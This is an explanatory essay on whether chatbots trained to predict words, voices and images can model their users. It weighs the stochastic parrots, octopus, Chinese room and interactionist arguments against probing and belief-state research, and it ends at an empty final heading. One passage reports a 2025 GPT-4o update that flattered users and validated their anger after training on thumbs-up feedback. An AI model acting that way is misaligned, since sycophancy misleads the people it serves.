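# Can an AI system that only matches words, voices and images have a model of the people who use it?

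## The claim, how these systems are trained, and what a model of a person could be

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them. Many language models now also take in sound, images or video, and these are called multimodal models.

People who use these AI systems often feel that the system has worked out something about them, such as that they are beginners or upset. A common answer is that it cannot have. On this view, the network was trained on an enormous number of recorded words, voices and pictures, and it outputs whatever usually goes with its input. When someone types that their mother has died, it produces condolences because condolences follow such sentences in the recordings. When a voice trembles, the output resembles what came after other trembling voices. Nobody put a description of the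 user into the system, and the matching works without one. The system therefore has no model of its users, of how they will react, or of what their faces and posture reveal. Academic critics have developed this view into a fuller argument, known as "stochastic parrots", but even the everyday version rests on a premise about what the training consists of, which anyone can check.

Few people have an accurate picture of how chatbots produce their answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, found that only 28% chose the answer that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Regular users did no better than the rest. If chatbots did use a database or a script, the claim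 would be more or less right, because stored answers contain nothing about the person asking. It is harder to judge whether a system that predicts words has a model of its users.

### How prediction training works

A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values learned during training, and passes the vectors through a series of layers.

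At each layer the network recomputes the vector at every position in the text. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the positions before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

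Training consists of adjusting the parameters until those probabilities are good. Developers run recorded text through the network and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T is

error = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If it gave that token a probability of 0.2, the position adds about 1.61 to the error; at 0.8 it adds about 0.22. An automatic procedure then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this over a vast body of text. This first stage is pre-training.

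The claim is partly right, since no label in the data marks the writer's mood or what the reader of a message already knew. The network can pick up traces of such facts only to the extent that they help it predict tokens, which they sometimes would. For example, suppose a customer's messages to a help desk get shorter and shorter. What the customer writes next depends a good deal on how much patience is left, so a network that kept track of patience would predict it better. But a network might also rely on shallower regularities, such as the length of the last message. The formula for the error doesn't specify which of these happens.

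These systems also convert sound and pictures into tokens. According to *Understand and count tokens*, Google's documentation for its Gemini models, an image of up to 384 pixels a side becomes 258 tokens and a second of audio becomes 32. Video is sampled at one frame per second by default, so a grimace that comes and goes between two frames never reaches the network.

### Post-training on people's ratings

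The everyday claim leaves out a second stage of training, called post-training. After pre-training, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples and on ratings of its own answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the network to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the network write responses to prompts, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

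*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a language model whose makers published its training stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the same post-training data, which consists of 2.1 million example answers, followed by 150,000 pairs in which one answer is marked as better than the other. About a seventh of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that real people had with a chatbot.

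Present chatbots have therefore learned from people's reactions to their output as well as from recordings. It is less clear how much this shows about whether they model people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. A system that predicted each user's reaction would collect more thumbs-up, but so would one that had only become more agreeable towards everyone, and the second explanation is enough to account for what OpenAI reported.

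### Activations and representations

If a network did keep track of something about its user, the place to look would be its activations, which are numbers. A pattern in those numbers is a representation if it carries information about something and the network uses it as information about that thing. The second condition is needed because a network can contain information that has little effect on its output.

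*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this in tasks unrelated to users. It tested six language models before and after post-training. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, with and without a "not" in them. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, several models gave answers that did not reflect it, and post-training fixed this. In another task, telling German texts by humans from texts by AI, the probes again did well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and post-training on average made the answers worse. Laubrock uses "represent" more loosely, for whatever a probe can recover. In either sense of the word, a bad answer is weak evidence that the information was missing, and a successful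 probe is weak evidence that the model used the information to answer.

### ELIZA, a program that did match keywords

One famous program fits the everyday claim almost exactly. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords and applies a template attached to the highest-ranking one. A template for "you … me" cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, discards the first, and puts the third into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle any other word in place of "hate" the same way. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives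 and run with the 1966 script, reproduced the published sample conversation except in two places.

ELIZA retains very little from one turn to the next. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, single out two devices. One is a counter that rotates through the stock replies, so that a second "sorry" from the user gets a different response. The other is a queue of the user's phrases containing "my", which the program brings back when it has nothing else to print. Weizenbaum noted that apart from those phrases ELIZA "throws away each of its inputs".

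Suppose a man types "I am not married" and, some lines later, "My wife worries about me". If we follow the published rules by hand, the program answers the first sentence with "Is it because you are not married that you came to me". It answers the second with "Tell me more about your family", because the script lists "wife" as a family word. The program keeps nothing from the first sentence except the position of its counter. It keeps a rearranged copy of the second, which it may later output as "Earlier you said your wife worries about you", but it never compares the two sentences.

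In a present-day chatbot, the input does contain both statements. Each time the network produces a token, it receives the conversation so far, including its own replies, up to a maximum length called the context window. In Google's example, a user gives his name as Bob in one message and asks for it in the next, and the second request contains the tokens of both messages. So when the network processes "my wife", attention can draw on "not married", and the reply could include a question about whether something has changed. Whether it does depends on how the network was trained. The parameters don't change between messages. Information about the user carries over in the transcript and in any notes that a product's memory feature has saved from earlier conversations.

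Prediction training does not always produce something richer than ELIZA, though. Friedman and colleagues trained small networks of the type that underlies modern chatbots on artificially generated ELIZA conversations. The networks quickly learned to pick the right rule in almost every kind of case, and had the most trouble with copying long phrases exactly and with the memory queue. When keyword rules produced all the data, next-token training yielded a fair imitation of those rules. People do not talk by ELIZA's rules, so the result does not show what a network learns from human conversation.

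Users' impressions cannot settle the question either. Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some ELIZA users that the program was not human, and he attributed this to the background knowledge and insight they read into its replies.

### Four senses of "a model of a person"

Weizenbaum also wrote that a later version should be able to "slowly build a model of the subject conversing with it", which the original lacked. In his example, the man above says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife. The program should tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced, while allowing that he may simply be confused. The current term is "user model", which means whatever a system represents about the person it is talking to, accurate or not.

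The phrase "a model of a person" covers more than that, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it for different things. Consider a tenant who asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about damp, for the third time. A system might have:

- *General knowledge of people.* Tenants whose complaints go unanswered tend to get angry, and they often fear for their deposit.
- *A record of this user's traits.* She is a nurse who works nights, and English is her second language.
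- *A record of this user's present beliefs and feelings.* She believes, wrongly, that complaining again will cost her the deposit, and she is worried.
- *A forecast of this user's reactions.* If the reply opens with a page of housing law, she will stop reading and ask for something shorter.

A system can have any of these without the rest. ELIZA's script had a little of the first. Weizenbaum gave the word "everybody" a high rank because people who complain about everybody are usually thinking of someone in particular, and he counted such rules as hypotheses about the world. He wrote them in by hand, and they applied to every user. A clinic's patient file has only the second. A network has the third without the fourth if it represents that the tenant is worried but this doesn't affect any prediction of what she will do. A program that has counted how often long replies end conversations can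 predict that a long reply will end this one, without any record of beliefs or feelings.

All four concern what information a system has about a person and what it does with that information. They differ from consciousness, feeling and caring. An airline's software may predict quite well which passengers will complain about a delay, and nobody supposes that it experiences anything. A swindler can follow a victim's hopes in detail without caring about the victim. A newborn baby presumably feels a great deal but can predict very little about the adult holding it. Finding out whether an AI system is conscious would therefore not tell us whether it has a model of its users.

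What psychologists call theory of mind is closer to the subject. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people rely on it constantly when they fit their words to what they think a listener knows. It is a general ability, so someone can have it and still know nothing about a particular person. The rival explanation is behaviour reading, which means predicting what someone will do from visible cues alone, without attributing any mental state. One system might predict an angry message from the tenant because it represents her as believing that her deposit is at risk. Another might predict the same message because her last one was full of exclamation marks. The two systems' predictions differ only when something changes what she believes but leaves the cues the same, for example if she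 mentions, still using exclamation marks, that the landlord has already returned the deposit.

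## Arguments that matching patterns cannot yield a model of a person

People who make the everyday claim start from a fact about how a system was trained and conclude that the system lacks something. Linguists and philosophers have tried to supply the missing step in quite different ways.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. The phrase "stochastic parrots" caught on, and Bender (2026), in a post titled *Stochastic Parrots*, recalls following it on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in how a new phrase develops.

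Much of the 2021 paper concerns the biases and risks of large models, but one passage bears directly on users. When people talk, it argues, they model each other's mental states. A language model's text does not rest on "any model of the reader's state of mind". The argument runs as follows:

1. The training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
2. The machine has no ability to share thoughts with a listener.
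3. A system can acquire a model of a reader's state of mind only through such sharing.
4. Therefore nothing the system writes rests on a model of the reader's state of mind.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues do not state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The premise about training data could refer to people sharing thoughts with listeners or to the network itself doing so. The data contain a huge amount of people doing this, in letters, forum threads and help-desk chats. They did not contain the network doing it, but that has changed somewhat because developers now also train on people's ratings of the network's own answers. A defender of the argument could still reasonably say that a thumbs-down conveys too little to count as sharing thoughts.

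The unstated premise is the weak one. The premise about data concerns what the network was trained on, while the conclusion concerns what the trained network computes. A harbour's log of water heights, for example, contains no record of the moon, but the heights follow the moon, and a person with a long enough log could work out the moon's cycle. A program that learns to predict the next height might come to compute something equivalent. It might also just repeat yesterday's figures about fifty minutes later, which works quite well. The log alone can't show which method the program uses, so someone has to examine the program or test it on days when the two methods give different predictions.

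Text carries traces of its writers in a similar way. Bender, Gebru and colleagues observe that when people read something by a stranger, they build a partial model of who the writer is and what the writer takes for granted. A competent reader can therefore get a model of a person from text alone. Bender, Gebru and colleagues attribute this to a linguistic competence that people have and machines lack. Their argument assumes that a network cannot acquire anything comparable through prediction, which is the point in dispute.

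Bender, Gebru and colleagues also deny less than the slogan suggests, since their denial covers only a model of the reader's state of mind, meaning present beliefs and feelings. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that language models absorb and reproduce associations about groups of people, such as the assumption that a doctor is a man. These associations are a crude and often false form of general knowledge about people, so they can hardly deny that language models have some such knowledge.

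The paper is more convincing when it warns that people read intentions into any fluent text, as ELIZA's users did. Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, argues that the fluency, overconfidence and interactive design of chatbots exploit this habit, and that researchers are misled as well as lay people. But this doesn't show that a system lacks a model of its users, since one that did keep track of them would presumably impress them just as much.

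### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), published a year before the "stochastic parrots" paper, makes a more exact argument. Bender and Koller define "form" as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting a real window open. In their account, a listener understands an expression by working out i from e, using the conventional meaning of the words, knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

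They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

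Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions, and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon, but O cannot help.

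Bender and Koller argue from two premises. The first is that speakers' intents lie outside the forms they produce. The second is that a learner who receives only forms cannot guess at intents and check those guesses. They conclude that such a learner cannot find out which intents go with which forms, however much text it gets.

The systems of the time struggled with the bear example. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen later got passable bear advice from GPT-3, its successor, after much work on the prompt. Chatbots now handle such requests routinely. But the essay also warns against treating the example as a test. Bender explained in a conference chat that it was meant to show what O's input lacks, whether or not O could fool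 A on a given occasion.

The story seems to bear on modelling people, because intents are mental states. But even before anyone mentions a catapult, O predicts B's replies with great accuracy, which is a forecast of a person's reactions. O doesn't know what words refer to, but a learner could predict reactions without knowing that. Suppose B turns curt whenever A mentions the ship that should have come in spring, and stays curt for several messages. Without ever having seen a ship, O could register the curtness, what sets it off and how long it lasts, and allow for all this in its predictions. The story leaves open whether O would then represent B as disappointed or would merely have a rule about curt messages, and showing O a ship would not settle the question.

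The catapult example does show a limit. If A is afraid that the rope will snap, a system that doesn't understand what rope is can have only a partial record of that fear. The octopus example is therefore evidence against a full record of someone's beliefs about physical things, but much weaker evidence against a record of mood, patience, or who has told what to whom. Bender and Koller expect O to do well at small talk, where mood often matters a lot, though they explain this by saying that small talk need only be coherent.

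Other critics doubt that O would fail the test. To pass, O only has to send the right forms, and *To Dissect an Octopus* develops the objection that O could in principle learn the exact function from A's messages to B's answers. Bender and Koller had considered a similar objection. They replied that people keep producing new intents about their changing inner and outer worlds, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and answer. That is a good reply if a system only memorises, but the octopus in their own story already generalises from nails to rope, and finding out how far a given system generalises requires testing it.

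Bender and Koller also restrict their thesis to systems that learn only from string prediction. They give the example of a system trained on a mass of English text and a separate mass of unlabelled photographs. They point out that asking this system how many dogs in a picture are jumping would be absurd, because nothing in its training connects the words with the pictures. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that do make such connections, for example dialogues with a record of whether communication succeeded, including signs like emotional stress and eye gaze. Multimodal models that learn from pictures together with text, and chatbots that learn from ratings of their answers, therefore fall at least partly outside the argument. Anyone who applies the octopus argument to a present-day chatbot has to show that these additions make no difference.

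### The Chinese room

Bender and Koller present their octopus as a successor to a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In their summary, a person in a room who speaks no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following fixed rules for consulting a library of Chinese books. The room appears from outside to understand Chinese, but no understanding takes place inside it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. The obvious reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if none of its parts do.

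*To Dissect an Octopus* stresses a difference between the two stories. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be found out sooner or later, whereas Searle assumes that the room answers as well as any Chinese speaker. Because of that assumption, his argument has little bearing on user models. Suppose a visitor mentions in her first note that dogs frighten her, and in her twentieth asks where she might go for a walk. To answer as a considerate Chinese speaker would, the room has to use the first note. The rules might tell the person inside to copy certain characters from it onto a card, and to consult the card whenever a question about outings comes in. The person doesn't know what the card is about, but it still carries information about the visitor and the room uses it as information about her, which is all that a representation requires.

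Followers of Searle could object that the characters on the card are about dogs only to people outside the room who can read them. This raises a serious question in the philosophy of language about what gives a symbol its meaning, but the room will recommend a walk away from dogs however philosophers answer it.

### Taking part in an exchange

Bender and Koller support their thesis with research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as interactionists, hold a similar view about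 understanding people in general.

Interaction theorists are reacting to two standard accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. In *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, Overgaard and Michael (2015) explain both with the example of an acquaintance who has just suffered an injustice and is flushed and frowning. According to "theory theory", an observer concludes that she is angry by applying general knowledge, such as the fact that people who suffer injustice tend to be angry. According to "simulation theory", the observer imagines being in her place and attributes the resulting mental state to her. Shaun Gallagher, whose "interaction theory" of 2001 started the movement, objected that both accounts neglect the exchange between the two people. He also holds that we can often see the anger in a face without inference or simulation.

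In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue that people's understanding of each other lies partly in their interaction. They cite a 1985 experiment in which babies and their mothers interacted through a pair of television monitors. When the experimenters replaced the mother's live picture with a recording from earlier in the same session, the babies became seriously upset. The recording showed all of her expressions, so De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the babies missed the ongoing engagement. They also describe a study in which pairs of people swung pendulums and tried not to synchronise. The pairs managed this when they looked away from each other, but tended strongly to synchronise when they could see each other. Neither person intended this pattern, and explaining it requires looking at the pair.

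The babies' distress in the experiment can also be read as evidence for a model inside the baby. A baby can notice that its mother's responses no longer fit only if it has some expectation of how she will respond, and that expectation is a simple forecast of her reactions.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo belong to the enactive school, which holds that cognition is the activity of a living body, and that things matter to this body because it must keep itself going. Birhane and McGann (2024) apply this view to language models in *Large Models of What?*. They argue that enthusiasts wrongly assume that a language is complete and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language is something embodied people do together with something at stake, and recording it makes it static. Stephen Downes, a writer on learning technology, replied in *Large Language Models (LLMs)* that he knew of nobody who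 makes these assumptions. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that an infant acquires language by interacting with a community in a shared world, whereas a language model predicts which words are likely to come next. He thinks this remains true of the model after training on human feedback.

Put as premises and conclusion, the interactionist case against language models is this:

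1. People understand each other by taking part in an exchange in which each keeps adjusting to the other.
2. Recordings preserve what the participants said and did, but nobody can take part in a recording.
3. Language models learn from recordings.
4. Therefore language models do not acquire the understanding that people have of each other.

The argument depends largely on how strongly one reads its first premise. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish three roles that interaction can play in understanding. It can be the context in which understanding happens, enable it, or be part of the understanding itself.

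Overgaard and Michael convincingly rebut the claim that nobody can understand a person without interacting with that person at the time. Theatre and film would be much duller if audiences could not see what the characters feel. Most children aged five or over can pass false-belief tests, which ask them to predict what a mistaken person will do, while only watching. In a heated discussion, a bystander may notice one party's sadness before the other party does. Overgaard and Michael accept that interaction often helps, and younger children score better on interactive versions of the tests. But they also cite evidence that people recognise joy and anger more readily in a face that looks straight at them, and fear and sadness more readily in one that looks away.

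The claim that understanding people requires interaction is stronger if it refers to past interaction. Film audiences have a lifetime of conversation behind them, so their success in understanding characters does not show that anyone could learn about people from films alone. Overgaard and Michael find it plausible that a child without intense social interaction would not develop a normal ability to understand others, and they add that theory theorists and simulation theorists already agree. But this point about children does not settle whether a network that learns from far more text than anyone could read can learn to understand people in another way, although a learner that only watches does face limits that one who acts does not.

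Present-day chatbots also do not learn only from recordings, since post-training includes people's reactions to their output. In use, a chatbot is less like the recorded mother than the argument suggests. Her image failed because it did not respond to the baby. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and the user's next message depends on the reply, although this exchange is slow and, in text, has no faces or voices.

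Writers who work with enactive ideas disagree about what to conclude. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists must accept either that language models can make sense of things without a living body, or that the models' kind of linguistic competence never required sense-making. It recommends accepting that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, instead treats a language model as part of a relation with its users, in which it helps to shape what they do.

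If interactionists are right that one can learn about people only by interacting with them, a system that had learned only from recordings would fall short mainly in two of the four senses of a model of a person. It would lack a good record of the user's present beliefs and feelings, which shift during the conversation, and it could not predict well any reactions that depend on what both sides do next. It could still have general knowledge of people, which recordings contain plenty of, and a record of traits, such as that the tenant is a nurse who works nights.

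If interaction is instead part of understanding itself, the argument doesn't rule out any of the four kinds of model. De Jaegher and Di Paolo deny that living beings get by through building accurate inner pictures of the world. On their view, even a person's understanding of a friend does not consist in having a model of the friend. A chatbot might have all four kinds of model and still lack understanding in their sense.

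### Predictions and definitions

Some of these arguments have testable consequences. If a chatbot has no model of the reader, its replies should stay the same when the user's beliefs change but the surface cues do not. Its activations should also contain no information about the user's state of mind that affects its replies, and several groups have looked for such information. Interactionists who think that learning requires taking part in interactions should expect systems to do worst when two parties have to adjust to each other, such as after a misunderstanding. Researchers could test Birhane and McGann's remarks about clarification questions and tone of voice in this way.

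The octopus thought experiment yields a weaker prediction. In the conference chat, Koller said that unrestricted communication will eventually expose a learner that had access only to form. The prediction specifies no task or deadline, so no single success refutes it. Bender and Koller do write that if translation systems that learn only by predicting text in each language separately became as accurate as systems that learn from translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their thesis. But they add that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

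*To Dissect an Octopus* describes the same move at a 2015 symposium. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. Morgenstern answered that the test would then not be what its designers had thought it was. This answer was sensible, because systems later scored over 90% and researchers found flaws that made the test easier than intended. But if a critic gives the same answer every time a system passes a test, no test result can count as evidence against the critic's view.

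Searle's room argument predicts nothing about how a system will behave, because Searle grants that the room behaves just as someone who understands would. The view that understanding consists partly in living interaction makes no such prediction either. Both are largely positions on how to use words such as "understand", and Shanahan is unusually open about this in his own case. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he denies that language models literally have beliefs, he means that "It is not always appropriate to use the word 'belief'" of them. He writes that the word originally belongs to talk about living, active human beings and other animals, and that a bare language model is a passive function that does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. One could restrict "model of a person" in the same way, to beings that live among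 people. That would leave open whether a chatbot's reply to the tenant with the damp flat depends on her mistaken belief about the deposit.

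## Arguments that predicting people requires a model of them

People who think that chatbots model their users agree with the critics that the networks learned to predict recorded text. People wrote most of that text, and what someone writes next depends on what they know, want and feel. They argue that a network with some estimate of these things should predict better than one without it, so training for better prediction should tend to produce such an estimate.

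### Averaging over kinds of writer

Suppose that writers come in several kinds, such as novices and experts, and that the network can't see which kind it is dealing with. By the rules of probability, the best prediction of the next word is then

p(next word | text so far) = Σ_k p(k | text so far) × p(next word | k, text so far).

To calculate the probability of a word, one multiplies the probability that each kind of writer would use it by the probability that the writer is of that kind, then adds up the results. As more text arrives, the probability of each kind changes according to Bayes' rule. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability that a writer of that kind would have written the new text.

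Take a computer help desk where novices and experts are equally common. Novices call some component a "thingy" with probability 0.2, and experts do so with probability 0.02. Once a customer has written "thingy", the probability that this customer is a novice is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91.

Suppose that 60% of novices and 10% of experts next ask for a definition. Before the word appeared, the best forecast of such a request was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Afterwards it is 0.91 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.1 ≈ 0.55. If we treat the request as a single yes-or-no prediction, a network that stuck to 0.35 for these customers would have an average error of about 0.77 on the measure used in training, compared with about 0.69 for a network that forecast 0.55, so training favours the updated forecast.

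But a network can make the better forecast without representing novices. It only needs the rule that 55% of people who write "thingy" go on to ask for a definition. This is behaviour reading, and with one cue and one outcome it is simpler than representing novices and just as accurate.

The rule becomes harder to maintain as cues accumulate. Twenty yes-or-no cues have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, most of which would appear rarely or never in the training text. The network can instead keep a running estimate of the odds that the user is a novice, without storing the individual cues, provided that the cues are independent of each other among novices and among experts. Each cue then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The word "thingy" raises the odds from even to 10 to 1. If experts are four times as likely as novices to paste in an error log, a pasted log lowers the odds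 to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

The same estimate also helps with every other prediction about the customer. Suppose there are a thousand things the customer might do. A separate rule for each, with a weight for each of 20 cues, needs 20,000 weights. A shared estimate needs 20 weights to form it and two probabilities for each outcome, or about 2,000 numbers. Needing fewer numbers is a better reason to expect a user model than accuracy alone, but the reduction depends on people differing in a few ways that affect much of what they write. It also matters less for a network with enough parameters and data to learn many separate rules.

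The kinds in the formula don't have to be psychological. A network could sort writers into groups that no language has a word for, as long as the groups helped it predict. The argument therefore supports the claim that the network estimates something about the writer, but it doesn't show that this corresponds to a belief or a feeling.

### Authors who contradict each other

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied this reasoning to the text that language models learn from. That text is full of contradictions, but a single document is mostly coherent because one person with particular beliefs and aims wrote it. To continue a document well, a network has to infer what sort of author wrote it. Andreas claimed that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write.

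Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Type-A authors believe one set of statements, type-B authors believe another, and type-O authors believe both. Each article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no information about who wrote them. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting activations to the average for type A, the network produced type-A text 89% of the time. The network had inferred the author's type from the text and used it to produce text, so its encoding of the type is a representation in the sense introduced earlier.

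These authors come in only three types and have no aims or moods. For real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's activations predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas says such results capture only a small part of what an author has in mind. A language model of the time could still contradict itself, writing that the narrator had never eaten their mother's grilled cheese before she died and that she used to make it all the time.

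This argument is about whoever wrote the text the network has to continue, while a chatbot's user writes only one side of a conversation. In pre-training, the network learns to predict both sides of recorded dialogues. Post-training rewards it for good answers but not for predicting the user's next message, so an estimate of the user will probably survive mainly where it improves the answers.

### Belief states in trained networks

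A novice stays a novice for the length of a conversation, but moods change. *Computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction that physicists first developed for chaotic systems, covers this case too. It treats text as the output of a source that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, a technical term that has nothing to do with what a user believes. In Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the rule for updating it is

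η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

Here η is the current list, x is the symbol that just appeared, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. Multiplying η by T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of each new state together with x. Multiplying the result by the column of ones (1) adds up these probabilities, and dividing by that total makes the new list sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, except that the hidden state can change.

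Shai and colleagues describe a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in the cycle the source starts. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be random and the one after that must be 0. If the first two are 1 and 0, the next is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. Both histories give the same forecast for the next digit, but a predictor that treated them as the same would forecast the following digit less accurately. Similarly, two customers might both be about to type "OK, thanks", but only one of them will return an hour later with a complaint.

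To see whether networks keep such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on artificial sources. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle. A linear readout of the network's activations reproduced this pattern, but not after the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which activations. Another source had many belief states that gave the same forecast for the next symbol but differed in ways that would matter later. The network kept this information. Distances between its activations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

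These sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the experiment did not test whether the network's predictions depended on the patterns. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on six publicly available language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave the models a separate prompt of 20,000 letters from each of 40 artificial sources. Their readouts recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they changed the activations to match a different belief state, the models' predictions generally moved towards what that state implied.

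Even so, shortcuts might explain much of the models' accuracy. The main model in the study typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy doesn't require a belief state. Their controls show that the activations held information beyond the forecast of the next letter, but they could not establish that this information affected predictions further ahead.

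The evidence gets weaker as the text gets more natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe on this network named the current direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was generated. But a probe on a second network, trained on text whose direction jumped at random, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from knowing which direction tends to follow which. With people, this would be like recognising that someone is angry without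 knowing that anger often gives way to embarrassment.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for similar patterns in large language models, without planting anything in the text. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. It is still unknown whether such patterns arise for the hidden variables of natural language, such as the kind of discourse or what a passage refers to.

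A conversation also has two parties who respond to each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the combined output of two simulated agents, each reacting to the other. The networks kept a separate estimate for each agent. When the researchers replaced one estimate with one from a different history, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied. Separate estimates are also more compact than a joint estimate over all combinations, taking 40 numbers instead of 59,048 for five agents in one of the simulations.

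This saving can disappear when part of the exchange is missing. In another simulation, hiding one agent's output increased how many numbers an ideal predictor needed from 8 to about 22. Leaving one speaker's gestures out of a transcript may have a similar effect. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two streams of data can be described as agents reacting to each other. Two separate estimates inside a network therefore do not prove that two minds produced the data, or that the network represents the sources as minds.

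### What the theorems about agents assume

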